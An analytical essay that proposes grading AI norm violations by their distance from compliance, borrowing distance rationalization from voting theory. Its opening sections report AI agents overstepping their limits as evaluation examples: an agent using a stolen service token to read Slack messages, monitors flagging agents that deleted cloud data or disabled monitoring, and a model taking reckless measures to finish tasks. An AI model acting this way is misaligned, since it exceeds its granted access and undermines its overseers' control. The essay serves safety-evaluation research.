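# Measuring degrees of norm violation in AI behaviour with distance methods from voting theory

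## Norm violations, pass/fail tests and voting rules: the basic terms

Safety evaluation checks whether an AI system follows the rules it should. Most evaluations record whether each output broke a rule and report how often that happened. A smaller body of work also tries to measure how badly an output broke the rule. One candidate for a principled measure is the distance from the output to the nearest output that would have followed the rule. Voting theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has used distances in a similar way since at least the late 1970s to explain why different election methods pick different winners.

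A rule for coding agents, AI systems that carry out software tasks for a user, might forbid them to use any access that the user has not approved. Suppose a user asks two agents why a service keeps sending duplicate notifications. One agent opens a settings file outside the folder that the user named, reads two lines and mentions this in its summary. The other takes a secret token from the service's settings and uses it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. The first case is invented, but the second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, and happened in a simulation of work inside the company. Both agents broke the rule, so a test that checks only for unapproved access fails both, and a developer who reads the results table cannot tell them apart.

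### Verdicts and grades

A norm is a rule or standard for behaviour, and a violation is an instance of breaking it. (In mathematics, "norm" has an unrelated meaning, the length of a vector.) A norm can be as broad as a company's content policy or as narrow as one instruction from one user. A pass/fail verdict shows only whether the system broke the norm. A graded score places the output on a scale with more than two steps.

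Graders often work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the output. The grader is now frequently a model judge, a language model that assesses another model's outputs. A model judge can give a pass/fail verdict instead of a graded score. For GPT-5, OpenAI had language models check each answer on a yes-or-no metric called "not_unsafe", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still uses it as the primary metric for disallowed content.

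Pass/fail results also dominate the research literature. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to see whether it produces harmful output. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful, and 21 report a harm score (some report both). *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, also found that most researchers use the success rate as a primary metric, and it notes criticism that two-way classification is too simple.

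A cut-off, the value at which pass becomes fail, can turn any grade into a verdict. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a model judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much the tested model showed some unwanted behaviour. The main figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or above. The tool can also report the average score, which keeps information that the cut-off discards.

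The choice of cut-off can change the measured attack success rate. Wan and colleagues counted successes in two ways from the same outputs and the same 1–5 grades. The rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3, but 1.3% when they counted only the top grade, as some papers in their review do. With a different judge, which used a 0–10 scale, the rate varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cut-offs, because that judge put nearly everything close to 0 or 10 and so was in effect giving pass/fail verdicts.

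Grading also involves arbitrary choices. HealthBench, a test of health advice, awards points for meeting rubric criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them, so OpenAI adjusts the score for length. GPT-5 leads the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 63.1 to 55.6 before the adjustment and by 57.7 to 57.0 after it, which means most of the original 7.5-point gap came from the length of GPT-5's answers.

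### How often, how badly and how sure

Safety reports often conflate the rate of violations, the severity of a violation, and the grader's confidence that a violation occurred, although the three can vary independently.

A violation rate describes a whole collection of outputs. From a simulated deployment, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. This estimate is useful, but it would be the same whether the violations were rude remarks or campaigns of threats.

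Severity is a property of a single output. In the simulation that produced the Slack case, OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behaviour in such work is minor, such as overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Grade 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a grade of 4.

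Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Flags at grades 1 and 2 made up 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. If OpenAI had published only a verdict that failed every flagged task, readers could not have distinguished Astra's 34 serious cases from the rest of its roughly 7,400 failures.

Astra did better on both counts. Nothing guarantees that. Here are three invented systems with 100 outputs each, on the same 0–4 scale:

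| System | Violations and their grades | Rate | Average grade per violation | Average grade over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at grade 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | two at grade 3, two at grade 4 | 4% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| C | four at grade 2 | 4% | 2.0 | 0.08 |

B and C score equally on a pass/fail test, and both score well above A. But B's violations are so much more severe than A's that B also has the worst average severity over all outputs. C's violations are also more severe than A's, but C has so few of them that its average over all outputs is the best. "Average severity" therefore means little without a statement of which outputs are averaged. Bloom's average, for instance, covers every transcript, including those with no violations.

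The averages in the table also treat the steps of the scale as equal, but OpenAI's definitions only put the grades in order of seriousness. Nobody has shown that a grade 3 is three times as bad as a grade 1, and the criterion changes between grades 3 and 4, from how strongly a user would object to whether the act served a plan.

Developers do encounter models that fail rarely but seriously. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In a passage that *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces, the company called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, but also the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Another passage, which the post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes, adds that the model rarely failed but that some of its actions when it did were "quite concerning", typically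 reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Severity only partly explains the greater risk, because the model was also more capable and Anthropic's staff gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. Still, a falling failure rate alone would have suggested that risk was falling, while Anthropic concluded that it had likely risen.

Confidence is the easiest of the three to mistake for severity, because software tends to express both as a number between 0 and 1. Google's *Safety and content filters*, documentation for the Gemini models, describes a filter that returns separate scores for each category of harm. The probability score is how likely the response is to involve the harm, and the severity score is how bad the harm would be. In one sample output, the category "dangerous content" has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43, so the filter rates the harm as almost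 certain to be present but only moderately severe.

Probability and severity scores can lead to different decisions about the same text. Google's *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might well find the second more severe. The filter it describes blocks by probability alone, so severe content with a low probability of being unsafe gets through. By default, the cloud version blocks text when either score reaches the chosen level.

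Multiplying the two scores does not solve the problem, because different cases can get the same product. A grader who is 90% sure of a grade 1 violation and a grader who is 30% sure of a grade 3 violation both get 0.9, but the first case can simply be logged, while a person needs to recheck the second. Bloom's single scale is ambiguous in a similar way, since a 5 out of 10 for "how much" a model showed a behaviour could mean a mild case or a doubtful one.

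### Votes, elections and distances

Voting theorists have worked on a similar problem. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, sets out the standard model. In this model, a vote is one voter's ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. An election is a set of candidates and a list of votes. A voting rule is a function that takes an election and returns the winner, or winners if there is a tie.

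Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Suppose three voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* in that order, and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, *a* beats *b* by three to two. Under the Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, *b* wins with seven points to six for *a*.

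The idea worth borrowing from voting theory is distance rationalization, which starts from elections whose winner nobody would dispute. If every voter ranks the same candidate first, that candidate should win. In any other election, the winner is whoever wins the nearest election in which all voters agree. In the example, two voters must change their ballots before all five agree on *a*, and three before all five agree on *b*, so *a* wins if distance is the number of changed ballots. Other distance measures can favour *b*. A voting rule explained this way is defined by which elections count as beyond dispute and how the distance between elections is measured.

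A distance here assigns a number to every pair of things and meets four conditions. The number is never negative, and it is zero if and only if the two things are identical. The distance from *x* to *y* is the same as the distance from *y* to *x*. Going from *x* to *y* by way of *z* is never shorter than going straight there.

These conditions allow different distances between rankings. The discrete distance is 0 if two rankings are the same and 1 otherwise. The swap distance is the number of pairs of candidates that the rankings put in opposite order. The swap distance between *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *c*, *b* is 1, and between *a*, *b*, *c* and its reversal *c*, *b*, *a* it is 3. The discrete distance is 1 in both cases.

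The same scheme can score AI outputs. An AI output takes the place of the actual election, and the compliant set, meaning all the outputs that fully satisfy the norm, takes the place of the undisputed elections. The violation score is the distance from the actual output to the nearest member of the compliant set, so a compliant output scores 0. If the evaluator uses the discrete distance, every other output scores 1, which gives a pass/fail verdict. A pass/fail test is therefore a case of this scheme with the coarsest distance available, and arguing for graded scores means arguing for a finer distance.

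Theorists usually say that a voting rule fails a fairness condition if it violates the condition in even a single election. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) objects that this hides how badly the rule fails, and measures the degree of violation in each election. It also separates that degree from the frequency of violations, which earlier researchers had already counted. The paper is a precedent for grading violations of a formal norm, but the inputs and outputs of voting rules are rankings, which are far easier to compare than paragraphs of advice or an hour of an agent's work.

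### An analogy to test

The voting model and the conditions on a distance are established mathematics, but the violation score for AI outputs is an analogy. No published safety evaluation appears to derive its scores this way. One of the analogy's weak points is that nobody can list every compliant answer to an open-ended request, whereas someone could in principle list every undisputed election for a fixed number of candidates and voters.

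Another weakness is that a voting rule uses distance only to find a winner, whereas a safety score reports the distance itself. Taking the square root of every distance between elections preserves the four conditions and every winner, but the same change can alter which AI system has the worse average. For example, if system X has one output at distance 9 from compliance and one at 0, while system Y has two at distance 4, X has the worse average, 4.5 against 4. With square roots, the averages are 1.5 for X and 2 for Y, so Y is worse. A distance that works for choosing winners may therefore not show which of two AI systems is safer.

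Whether distance methods from voting theory are worth using to grade norm violations depends partly on whether evaluators can write down a compliant set and a distance they would defend before they see the results. They need to choose the distance first because almost any voting rule is the nearest-consensus rule for some distance, often a very unnatural one, as Elkind and colleagues explain. Finding a distance that reproduces the scores an evaluator already wanted therefore does not justify those scores.

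If two defensible distances give opposite rankings of the same systems, the published ranking reflects the evaluator's preference for one distance as much as the systems' behaviour.

Unlike pass/fail verdicts, grades could help safety evaluators distinguish the agent that read two lines from the agent that took the token. But grading is also harder, because graders may agree that a violation occurred and still disagree about its size, and the person who approves or blocks a release still needs a yes or a no.

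## How a consensus and a distance produce a voting rule

Distance rationalization picks a winner and also scores each losing candidate by the distance from the actual election to the nearest one she would win beyond dispute. An evaluator grading norm violations needs the same kind of score, so it matters how much of it comes from the votes and how much from the theorist's choices.

### Four kinds of consensus

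Elkind and colleagues work with four consensus classes, each a set of elections with one undisputed winner:

- **Strong unanimity:** all voters submit the same ranking, and the candidate at the top of it wins.
- **Unanimity:** all voters rank the same candidate first, though they may disagree about the rest.
- **Majority:** more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first.
- **Condorcet:** one candidate beats every rival head to head, meaning that for each rival more than half of the voters prefer her to that rival. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on voting in 1785.

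Each class contains the one before it. For instance, an election with a majority winner always has a Condorcet winner too. As the class grows, the distance to the nearest consensus election that a given candidate wins either shrinks or stays the same.

In the earlier election, three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*. This election is not unanimous in either sense. But it belongs to the majority class, because three of the five voters rank *a* first, and to the Condorcet class, because *a* beats *b* and *c* by three to two. Whether it falls short of consensus therefore depends on which class the theorist picked.

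Other classes are possible. *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) treats majority and unanimity as two ends of a scale. More than some fraction of the voters must agree, and the theorist can set that fraction anywhere from a half upwards, so a two-thirds majority would lie in between. The mathematics works for all of these classes and gives no reason to prefer one.

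### The score of a candidate

Given a consensus class and a distance between elections, a candidate's score is the distance from the actual election to the nearest consensus election that she wins. The candidate with the lowest score wins. A voting rule is distance rationalizable if some class and some distance produce exactly the rule's winners in every election.

Elkind and colleagues build the distance between elections vote by vote. They measure the distance between each voter's actual ranking and the same voter's ranking in the consensus election, then turn these distances into a single number with a combining function, usually the sum. They call the result a votewise distance.

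In the five-voter election, suppose consensus means unanimity. The discrete distance counts changed ballots, so *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 3, as before, and *c* scores 5.

The swap distance depends on how many places a candidate has to move up. Moving *a* from third place to first takes two swaps for each of two voters, so *a* scores 4. Three voters rank *b* second, and moving *b* to first takes one swap for each of them, so *b* scores 3. *c* scores 8, so *b* now wins with the lowest score.

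Both calculations use the same votes and the same definition of consensus. The winner changes because the swap distance gives a last place twice as much weight as a second place, while the discrete distance gives both the same weight.

These two calculations reproduce the plurality and Borda rules. With unanimity and the discrete distance, a candidate's score is the number of voters who do not rank her first, so the plurality winner has the lowest score. With unanimity and the swap distance, her score is the number of swaps needed to bring her to the top of every ballot. Hadjibeyli and Wilson point out that this equals the highest possible Borda total minus her actual Borda points. Here the highest possible total is 10 and the candidates' Borda points are 6, 7 and 2, so their scores are 4, 3 and 8.

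If consensus instead means that there is a Condorcet winner, *a* scores 0 under any distance because she already is one. Candidate *b* needs one swap, because if one voter changes *a*, *b*, *c* to *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* beats *a* by three to two. Candidate *c* needs four swaps. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed this rule of counting swaps.

Combining strong unanimity with the swap distance gives the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that requires the fewest total swaps to make every ballot match it. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* requires 4 swaps, and the best ranking with *b* on top (*b*, *a*, *c*) requires 5, so *a* wins.

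The table lists rules that Elkind and colleagues or Hadjibeyli and Wilson derive from a consensus class and a votewise distance, with the scores each combination gives in the five-voter election.

| Consensus class | Distance between votes | Combining function | Voting rule | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unanimity | Discrete | Sum | Modal ranking | 2, 3, 5 | *a* |
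| Strong unanimity | Swap | Sum | Kemeny | 4, 5, 10 | *a* |
| Unanimity | Discrete | Sum | Plurality | 2, 3, 5 | *a* |
| Unanimity | Swap | Sum | Borda | 4, 3, 8 | *b* |
| Unanimity | Swap | Largest | Threshold | 2, 1, 2 | *b* |
| Majority | Discrete | Sum | Plurality | 0, 1, 3 | *a* |
| Majority | Swap | Sum | Majority version of Borda | 0, 1, 4 | *a* |
| Majority | Most places any candidate moves | Largest | Simplified Bucklin | 0, 1, 2 | *a* |
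| Condorcet | Discrete | Sum | Voter replacement | 0, 1, 3 | *a* |
| Condorcet | Swap | Sum | Dodgson | 0, 1, 4 | *a* |
| Condorcet | Swap | Largest | Dodgson∞ | 0, 1, 2 | *a* |

The modal ranking rule picks the most common ballot. Simplified Bucklin elects every candidate whom more than half of the voters rank in their top *k*, where *k* is the smallest number for which such a candidate exists.

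Plurality appears twice, once with unanimity as the consensus and once with majority. Both versions elect the same candidate in every election, but *a* scores 2 under unanimity and 0 under majority. A theorist who only wants to explain plurality can use either version. Someone who wants to report the score has to choose one, because the voting rule does not determine the score, and "two ballots away from consensus" and "already a consensus" are different findings about the same votes.

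A less obvious defect of the majority class is that duplicating every voter can change the winner, even though the proportions of the votes stay the same. Elkind and colleagues construct a six-voter election in which *b* needs 3 swaps to become the majority winner and *c* needs 4, so the majority version of Borda elects *b*. When every voter is duplicated, *b* needs 5 swaps and *c* still needs 4, so *c* wins. A majority is four voters out of six but only seven out of twelve, so *c*, who has half of the first places, is one voter short in both elections. An evaluator who scored a collection of outputs against a "more than half" standard could have the same problem if the collection changed size.

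A consensus and a distance may also produce a different rule from the one they seem to define. Young's rule elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest voters are removed. Meskanen and Nurmi (2008) had matched it with the Condorcet class and the discrete distance. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, showed that this is wrong, because the discrete distance counts changed ballots, and changing a ballot does more than removing it. In the five-voter election, *b* needs one changed ballot but two removals. Candidate *c* needs three changed ballots, but no number of removals would make *c* the Condorcet winner, because every voter prefers *b* to *c*. The combination produced a rule that nobody had studied, which they named the voter replacement rule.

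*Deepest voting on rankings* (2026) uses a related framework that selects rankings by their distance from the votes. It recovers Kemeny from the swap distance, and Borda from a distance based on squared differences in position. It also proves that the distance that adds up how many places each candidate moves does not give Bucklin's rule, although this distance seemed the natural match because Bucklin's rule works with medians.

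### Taking the largest distance instead of the sum

Summing the voters' distances lets many small disagreements outweigh a large one. If the combining function takes the largest distance instead, only the most dissatisfied voter affects the result. With unanimity and the swap distance, replacing the sum with the maximum changes the rule from Borda to the threshold rule, which elects the candidate whose worst position on any ballot is highest.

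In the five-voter election *b* still wins, but the scores are less informative. Candidates *a* and *c* now tie at 2, since each has at least one voter who ranks her last. Under the sum they scored 4 and 8.

With a more lopsided electorate, replacing the sum with the largest distance changes the winner as well. Suppose 99 voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* and one ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Under the sum, *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 99, so *a* wins. Under the largest distance, *a* scores 2 because one voter ranks her last, and *b* scores 1, so *b* wins even though 99% of the voters rank *a* first.

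The discrete distance is almost useless when the combining function takes the largest distance. Every candidate scores 1 unless all voters rank her first, so all the candidates tie whenever voters disagree about who should be first. The same choice between summing the distances and taking the largest arises when one AI output breaks several norms.

### A consensus that is easy to recognise and hard to reach

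Checking whether an election has a Condorcet winner is easy, since it only requires comparing each pair of candidates and counting votes. Finding how far the election is from having a particular Condorcet winner is much harder, because the number of ways to spread swaps over the ballots grows very quickly and a swap that helps a candidate against one rival may not help against another.

Elkind and colleagues cite two results on the difficulty of finding the winner under Dodgson's rule. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that the problem is hard in general, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe determined exactly how hard in 1997. A method that always finds the winner in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the election, would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in the class NP. Nobody knows whether such methods exist. Finding the winner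 under the voter replacement rule is hard in the same way.

A different combining function can remove the problem. Dodgson∞ replaces the sum of the swaps with the largest number of swaps on any one ballot. A candidate's score is the number of rounds she needs to become the Condorcet winner, where each round moves her up one place on every ballot that doesn't already rank her first. In the five-voter election, *b* needs one round and *c* needs two. Unlike Dodgson's own rule, this version also always gives the same result when every voter is duplicated.

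Another option is to approximate Dodgson's rule. *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind and Slinko, 2016) describes an approximation that Tideman proposed in 1987. It scores each candidate by adding up the margins by which she loses her head-to-head contests, which takes only simple counting. In the five-voter election, the scores are 0, 1 and 6, compared with Dodgson's 0, 1 and 4. The order is the same, but the gap between *b* and *c* is larger, which matters more to someone who reports scores than to someone who only needs a winner.

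A violation score could face the same obstacle, since an evaluator may be able to tell at once whether an output complies with a norm but have no practical way to find the nearest compliant output.

### Why almost any rule can be rationalized

Lerer and Nitzan (1985), in *Some general results on the metric rationalization for social decision rules*, and Nitzan and Campbell (1986), in *Social compromise and social metrics*, proved that almost every voting rule has a distance rationalization. Having one is therefore not a strong argument for a rule. Suppose that each candidate wins at least one election in the consensus class and can win some election outright under the voting rule. Then a suitable distance exists as long as the rule agrees with the consensus, meaning that it elects the undisputed winner, and nobody else, in every consensus election.

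The proof constructs the distance from the rule itself. Hadjibeyli and Wilson write out the version that Nitzan and Campbell used:

- The distance between an election and itself is 0.
- The distance between two different elections is 1 if one of them has a single winner under the rule and that candidate is also among the winners of the other.
- In all other cases the distance is 2.

This satisfies all four conditions on a distance. It is symmetric, and the triangle inequality holds because the distances through a third election add up to at least 1 + 1 = 2, while the direct distance is never more than 2.

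When the rule is Borda and the consensus is unanimity, any unanimous election that *b* wins is at distance 1, because *b* is the Borda winner of the five-voter election. Every unanimous election that *a* wins is at distance 2, because its only winner is not a winner of the actual election. Candidate *b* is therefore nearest, which matches the Borda result. If the distance is defined with plurality instead, *a* is at distance 1 and *b* is at distance 2.

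This distance depends on the votes only through the result the rule has already produced. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) objects to such a distance because it compares the outcomes of elections, not the elections themselves.

Because a rule must agree with the consensus, the choice of consensus class excludes some rules whatever the distance. In the five-voter election, a majority ranks *a* first, but Borda elects *b*. So no distance can make Borda the nearest-majority rule or the nearest-Condorcet rule.

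### What votewise distances exclude

Elkind and colleagues respond by allowing only the four consensus classes and votewise distances. This rules out the contrived distance, because it depends on who won each election as a whole, while a votewise distance must start from individual ballots.

The restriction excludes single transferable vote, which many places use in elections. In the single-winner version, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, her votes pass to the next candidate on each ballot, and this repeats until one candidate is left.

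A small example shows why no votewise distance fits. Suppose two voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Candidate *c* drops out, the fifth vote passes to *a*, and *a* wins three to two. If the fifth voter had ranked them *c*, *b*, *a* instead, the vote would have passed to *b*, who would have won.

Suppose consensus means unanimity, the combining function is the sum, and the distance treats all candidates alike. Then the distance needed to move a candidate to the top of a ballot depends only on her position. Call this distance *s* from second place and *t* from third. In the first election *a* scores 2*t* + *s* and *b* scores 2*s* + *t*, so *a* wins only if *t* is smaller than *s*. In the second, *a* scores 3*t* and *b* scores 3*s*, so *b* wins only if *s* is smaller than *t*. These conditions contradict each other, so no such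 distance can produce both results.

Elkind and colleagues prove the same for strong unanimity and majority, and for every combining function that ignores the order of the voters and never falls when an individual distance rises. The Condorcet class also fails, because single transferable vote can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Meskanen and Nurmi found a distance that rationalizes the rule with unanimity, but it is not votewise.

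The restriction also makes positive results possible. One concerns scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, which give a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Suppose that consensus means unanimity, the combining function is the sum, the distance treats all candidates alike, and moving a lower-placed candidate to the top never counts as a smaller change than moving a higher-placed one. Elkind and colleagues show that these conditions produce exactly the scoring rules, if the distance between some different ballots is also allowed to be zero. Their result closely follows an earlier one by Lerer and Nitzan.

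Some properties of a rule also follow from its components. If neither the combining function nor the consensus class depends on the order of the voters, the rule doesn't either. If a rule uses unanimity and sums the distances, two groups of voters that both elect *a* will also elect *a* when they vote together. The Kemeny rule, which uses strong unanimity, lacks this property.

The restriction still allows many different voting rules. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a last place 0, and a second place *w*, somewhere in between. In the five-voter election, *a* has 3 points and *b* has 2 + 3*w*, so *b* wins whenever *w* is above one third. For each value of *w*, some votewise distance gives exactly the same result as this scoring. Restricting the distances prevents a theorist from building the desired winner into the definition, but someone still has to justify giving second place more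 or less than a third of a point.

The same freedom exists when the distance itself is of interest. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) uses distances between ballots to find and summarise clusters of like-minded voters, without electing anyone. The reputation of the voting rule that a distance produces therefore can't justify using that distance, and the same would be true for a violation score.

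### Votes as noisy reports of the truth

One argument for why the nearest consensus should matter goes back to Condorcet. Suppose some ranking of the candidates is objectively correct, and voters disagree only because they make mistakes. Then a good voting rule should find the ranking that makes the actual votes most likely.

Mallows's model is the standard one for such mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a voter judges a pair of candidates correctly, with *p* above one half, and let φ be *p*/(1 − *p*). Each pair that a ballot puts in the wrong order makes that ballot φ times less likely. If the voters err independently, the probabilities of their ballots multiply, so the probability of the whole election falls by a factor of φ for every swap between the ballots and the correct ranking. The most likely ranking is therefore the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total swap distance to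 the ballots.

In the five-voter election with *p* equal to two thirds, φ is 2. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* is 4 swaps from the votes and *b*, *a*, *c* is 5, so the votes are twice as likely if *a*, *b*, *c* is correct as they are if *b*, *a*, *c* is. Each additional swap halves the likelihood, which gives the distance a unit. Taking the square root of every distance would leave the winner unchanged but break this relation.

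The Kemeny rule has both a distance explanation and a likelihood explanation, and both use the same function. In *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko ask which other rules have both explanations. The two correspond most directly when consensus means strong unanimity and the combining function is the sum, because a single ranking then represents the whole consensus election. A distance *d* between ballots can then define an error model in which a ballot's probability is proportional to *e* to the power −*d*.

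Plurality also has both explanations, but no single function provides them. Suppose two voters submit *a*, *c*, *b* and one submits *b*, *c*, *a*. Plurality orders the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* by first places, so this would have to be the nearest ranking, but *a*, *c*, *b* is nearer under any distance. The total distance for *a*, *c*, *b* is the distance between the two kinds of ballot. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the distance from *a*, *c*, *b* to *a*, *b*, *c* plus the distance from *a*, *b*, *c* to *b*, *c*, *a*. The total for *a*, *b*, *c* includes both of these distances and counts the first one twice. Borda fits less well, since with three candidates no distance that treats them alike gives Borda under strong unanimity and the sum, and single transferable vote does not fit at all.

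Borda does have a likelihood explanation of another kind, for a voter who only wants to know which candidate is best. The probability that *a* is best is the combined probability of all rankings with *a* on top. If every ranking is equally likely before the votes come in, and *p* is two thirds, *a* has a 57% chance of being best and *b* has a 42% chance. If *p* is 0.55, *b* has a 44% chance and *a* has a 40% chance. The two are equally likely to be best when *p* is about 0.59. *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* gives the general result that the most likely best candidate is a Kemeny winner when voters are almost always right, and a Borda winner when they are barely better than a coin toss.

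This makes the choice of consensus partly an empirical question. Both rules use the same swap distance, and someone who knew how reliable the voters were could work out whether the Kemeny winner or the Borda winner was more likely to be the right choice.

However, the argument makes the strong assumptions that a correct ranking exists, that voters err independently and at the same rate, and that their errors take the form the distance describes. Even if these assumptions hold, the distance measures only how strong the votes are as evidence against a candidate. Applied to AI outputs, it would measure how unlikely it is that a system trying to comply would produce a given output by mistake, rather than how bad that output is. It would also be of little use for assessing a system that broke the norm on purpose.

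### Distance as the cost of reaching agreement

Boutilier and Procaccia, in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (2012), model a group that repeatedly chooses a winner, where each choice can actually move voters towards a consensus. In each round, a voter who does not rank the current winner first either adopts the nearest ranking that puts the winner first or keeps the old one. The group earns one point per round for every voter who ranks the current winner first, and later points count for less.

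Boutilier and Procaccia set the chance that a voter changes sides so that the expected loss of points before the switch equals the distance the voter has to travel. If a point in the next round is worth a fraction γ of a point now, the chance for a voter at distance *d* is (1/*d* − (1 − γ))/γ. The value of always choosing the same candidate is then the value of permanent unanimity minus that candidate's score. The best policy is therefore to choose the candidate with the lowest score, who is the distance-rationalized winner.

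Suppose γ is 0.9 in the five-voter election. Permanent unanimity is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points. With the swap distance, a voter who ranks the winner second is certain to support her after one round, and a voter who ranks her third has a 4/9 chance of switching to support her in each round. Staying with *a* is worth 46 points, with *b* 47 and with *c* 42. With the discrete distance, every opponent supports the winner after one round, so *a* is worth 48 points, *b* 47 and *c* 45.

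Defining voting rules by a consensus and a distance turns the disagreement between plurality and Borda into the question of whether voters who rank a candidate last are harder to win over than those who rank her second. It also gives ratios of distances a meaning, which the bare voting model does not. Choosing a candidate who is twice as far from unanimity loses the group twice as much agreement. The proof does not need the distance to be symmetric, so the distance towards consensus may be greater than the distance away from it. That would suit norm violations, since deleting a file takes less effort than recovering it.

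For a violation score, distance is more naturally read as how much an output must change to comply than as a likelihood, though the size of the change can still differ from the harm the output does. For example, an answer that states ten times the safe dose of a drug could do serious harm, but correcting it may take one keystroke.

The result covers only unanimous consensus and the sum of the voters' distances. Boutilier and Procaccia expect the majority and Condorcet classes to be much harder, because one can no longer check voter by voter whether the group has reached a consensus. They expect a similar problem when the largest distance replaces the sum. They also acknowledge that the result holds only for very specific models of how opinions change, and describe it as a proof of concept.

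The most serious limitation is that the paper derives the voters' behaviour from the distance. For any votewise distance that uses the sum, one can construct voters who change their minds at the matching rate, so the existence of such voters does not favour one distance over another. Evidence about how real voters change their minds could, but the paper offers none.

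## Grading a model that ranks or aggregates options

A violation score is easiest to define when an AI system's output is a ranking, because anyone can count the swaps between two rankings without a grader. Language models now routinely order search results and recommendations, and pick one option for several users who want different things. The norms can also come from voting theory, whose axioms are conditions that theorists think a good voting rule should meet.

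### Independence and unanimity

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the order of two candidates in the result to depend only on how the voters order those two. If the result puts *a* above *b*, it should still do so after *c* withdraws, since nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. Unanimity requires that if every voter ranks *a* above *b*, the result does too.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship, meaning a rule whose result always copies the same voter, satisfies both axioms in every election. Every other rule fails at least one axiom in some election, so a pass/fail test gives little help in choosing a rule.

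Sana and colleagues replace each verdict with a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For independence, they remove one candidate from every ballot and run the rule again. They then count the swaps between the new ranking and the old ranking with that candidate deleted. They repeat this for each of the *m* candidates and add up the swaps. Each removal leaves *m* − 1 candidates, and reversing their order completely would take (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 swaps, so the formula is:

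independence score = 1 − (total swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2)

A score of 0.9 means that removing a candidate moves the others, on average, a tenth of the way to a complete reversal.

The unanimity score depends on a single pair of candidates. For each pair, Sana and colleagues find the share of voters who order it the same way as the result. *M* is the smallest of these shares, and the formula is:

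unanimity score = *M*/(1 − *M*) if *M* is below one half, and 1 otherwise

The score is 0 if the result reverses a unanimous preference and 1 if it overrules no majority.

Suppose four voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, three rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Plurality gives *a*, *b*, *c*, with four, three and two first places. Borda gives *b*, *a*, *c*, with 12, 8 and 7 points. Once one candidate is gone, both rules simply follow the majority between the other two:

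| Removed candidate | New order under both rules | Old order under plurality | Old order under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* |
| *b* | *c*, *a* | *a*, *c* (one swap) | *a*, *c* (one swap) |
| *c* | *b*, *a* | *a*, *b* (one swap) | *b*, *a* |

Plurality and Borda both fail the axiom in this election, but Plurality makes two of the three possible swaps and scores 1/3, while Borda makes one and scores 2/3.

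Both rules score 0.8 on unanimity. Only four of the nine voters agree with plurality that *a* belongs above *b*, and the same four agree with both rules that *a* belongs above *c*. *M* is therefore 4/9 for each rule, and 4/9 divided by 5/9 is 0.8. The scores are equal even though plurality contradicts two majorities and Borda only one. A swap distance would reflect this difference, because the majorities put the candidates in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, which is two swaps from plurality's result and one from Borda's.

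The name of the unanimity score is also a little misleading. The nine voters aren't unanimous on any pair, so neither rule has broken the unanimity axiom here. A rule satisfies that axiom as long as its score stays above 0 in every election. Scores between 0 and 1 measure departure from a stricter norm, that the result should respect every majority. An evaluator who subtracted 0.8 from 1 would therefore be wrong to report the remaining 0.2 as a unanimity violation.

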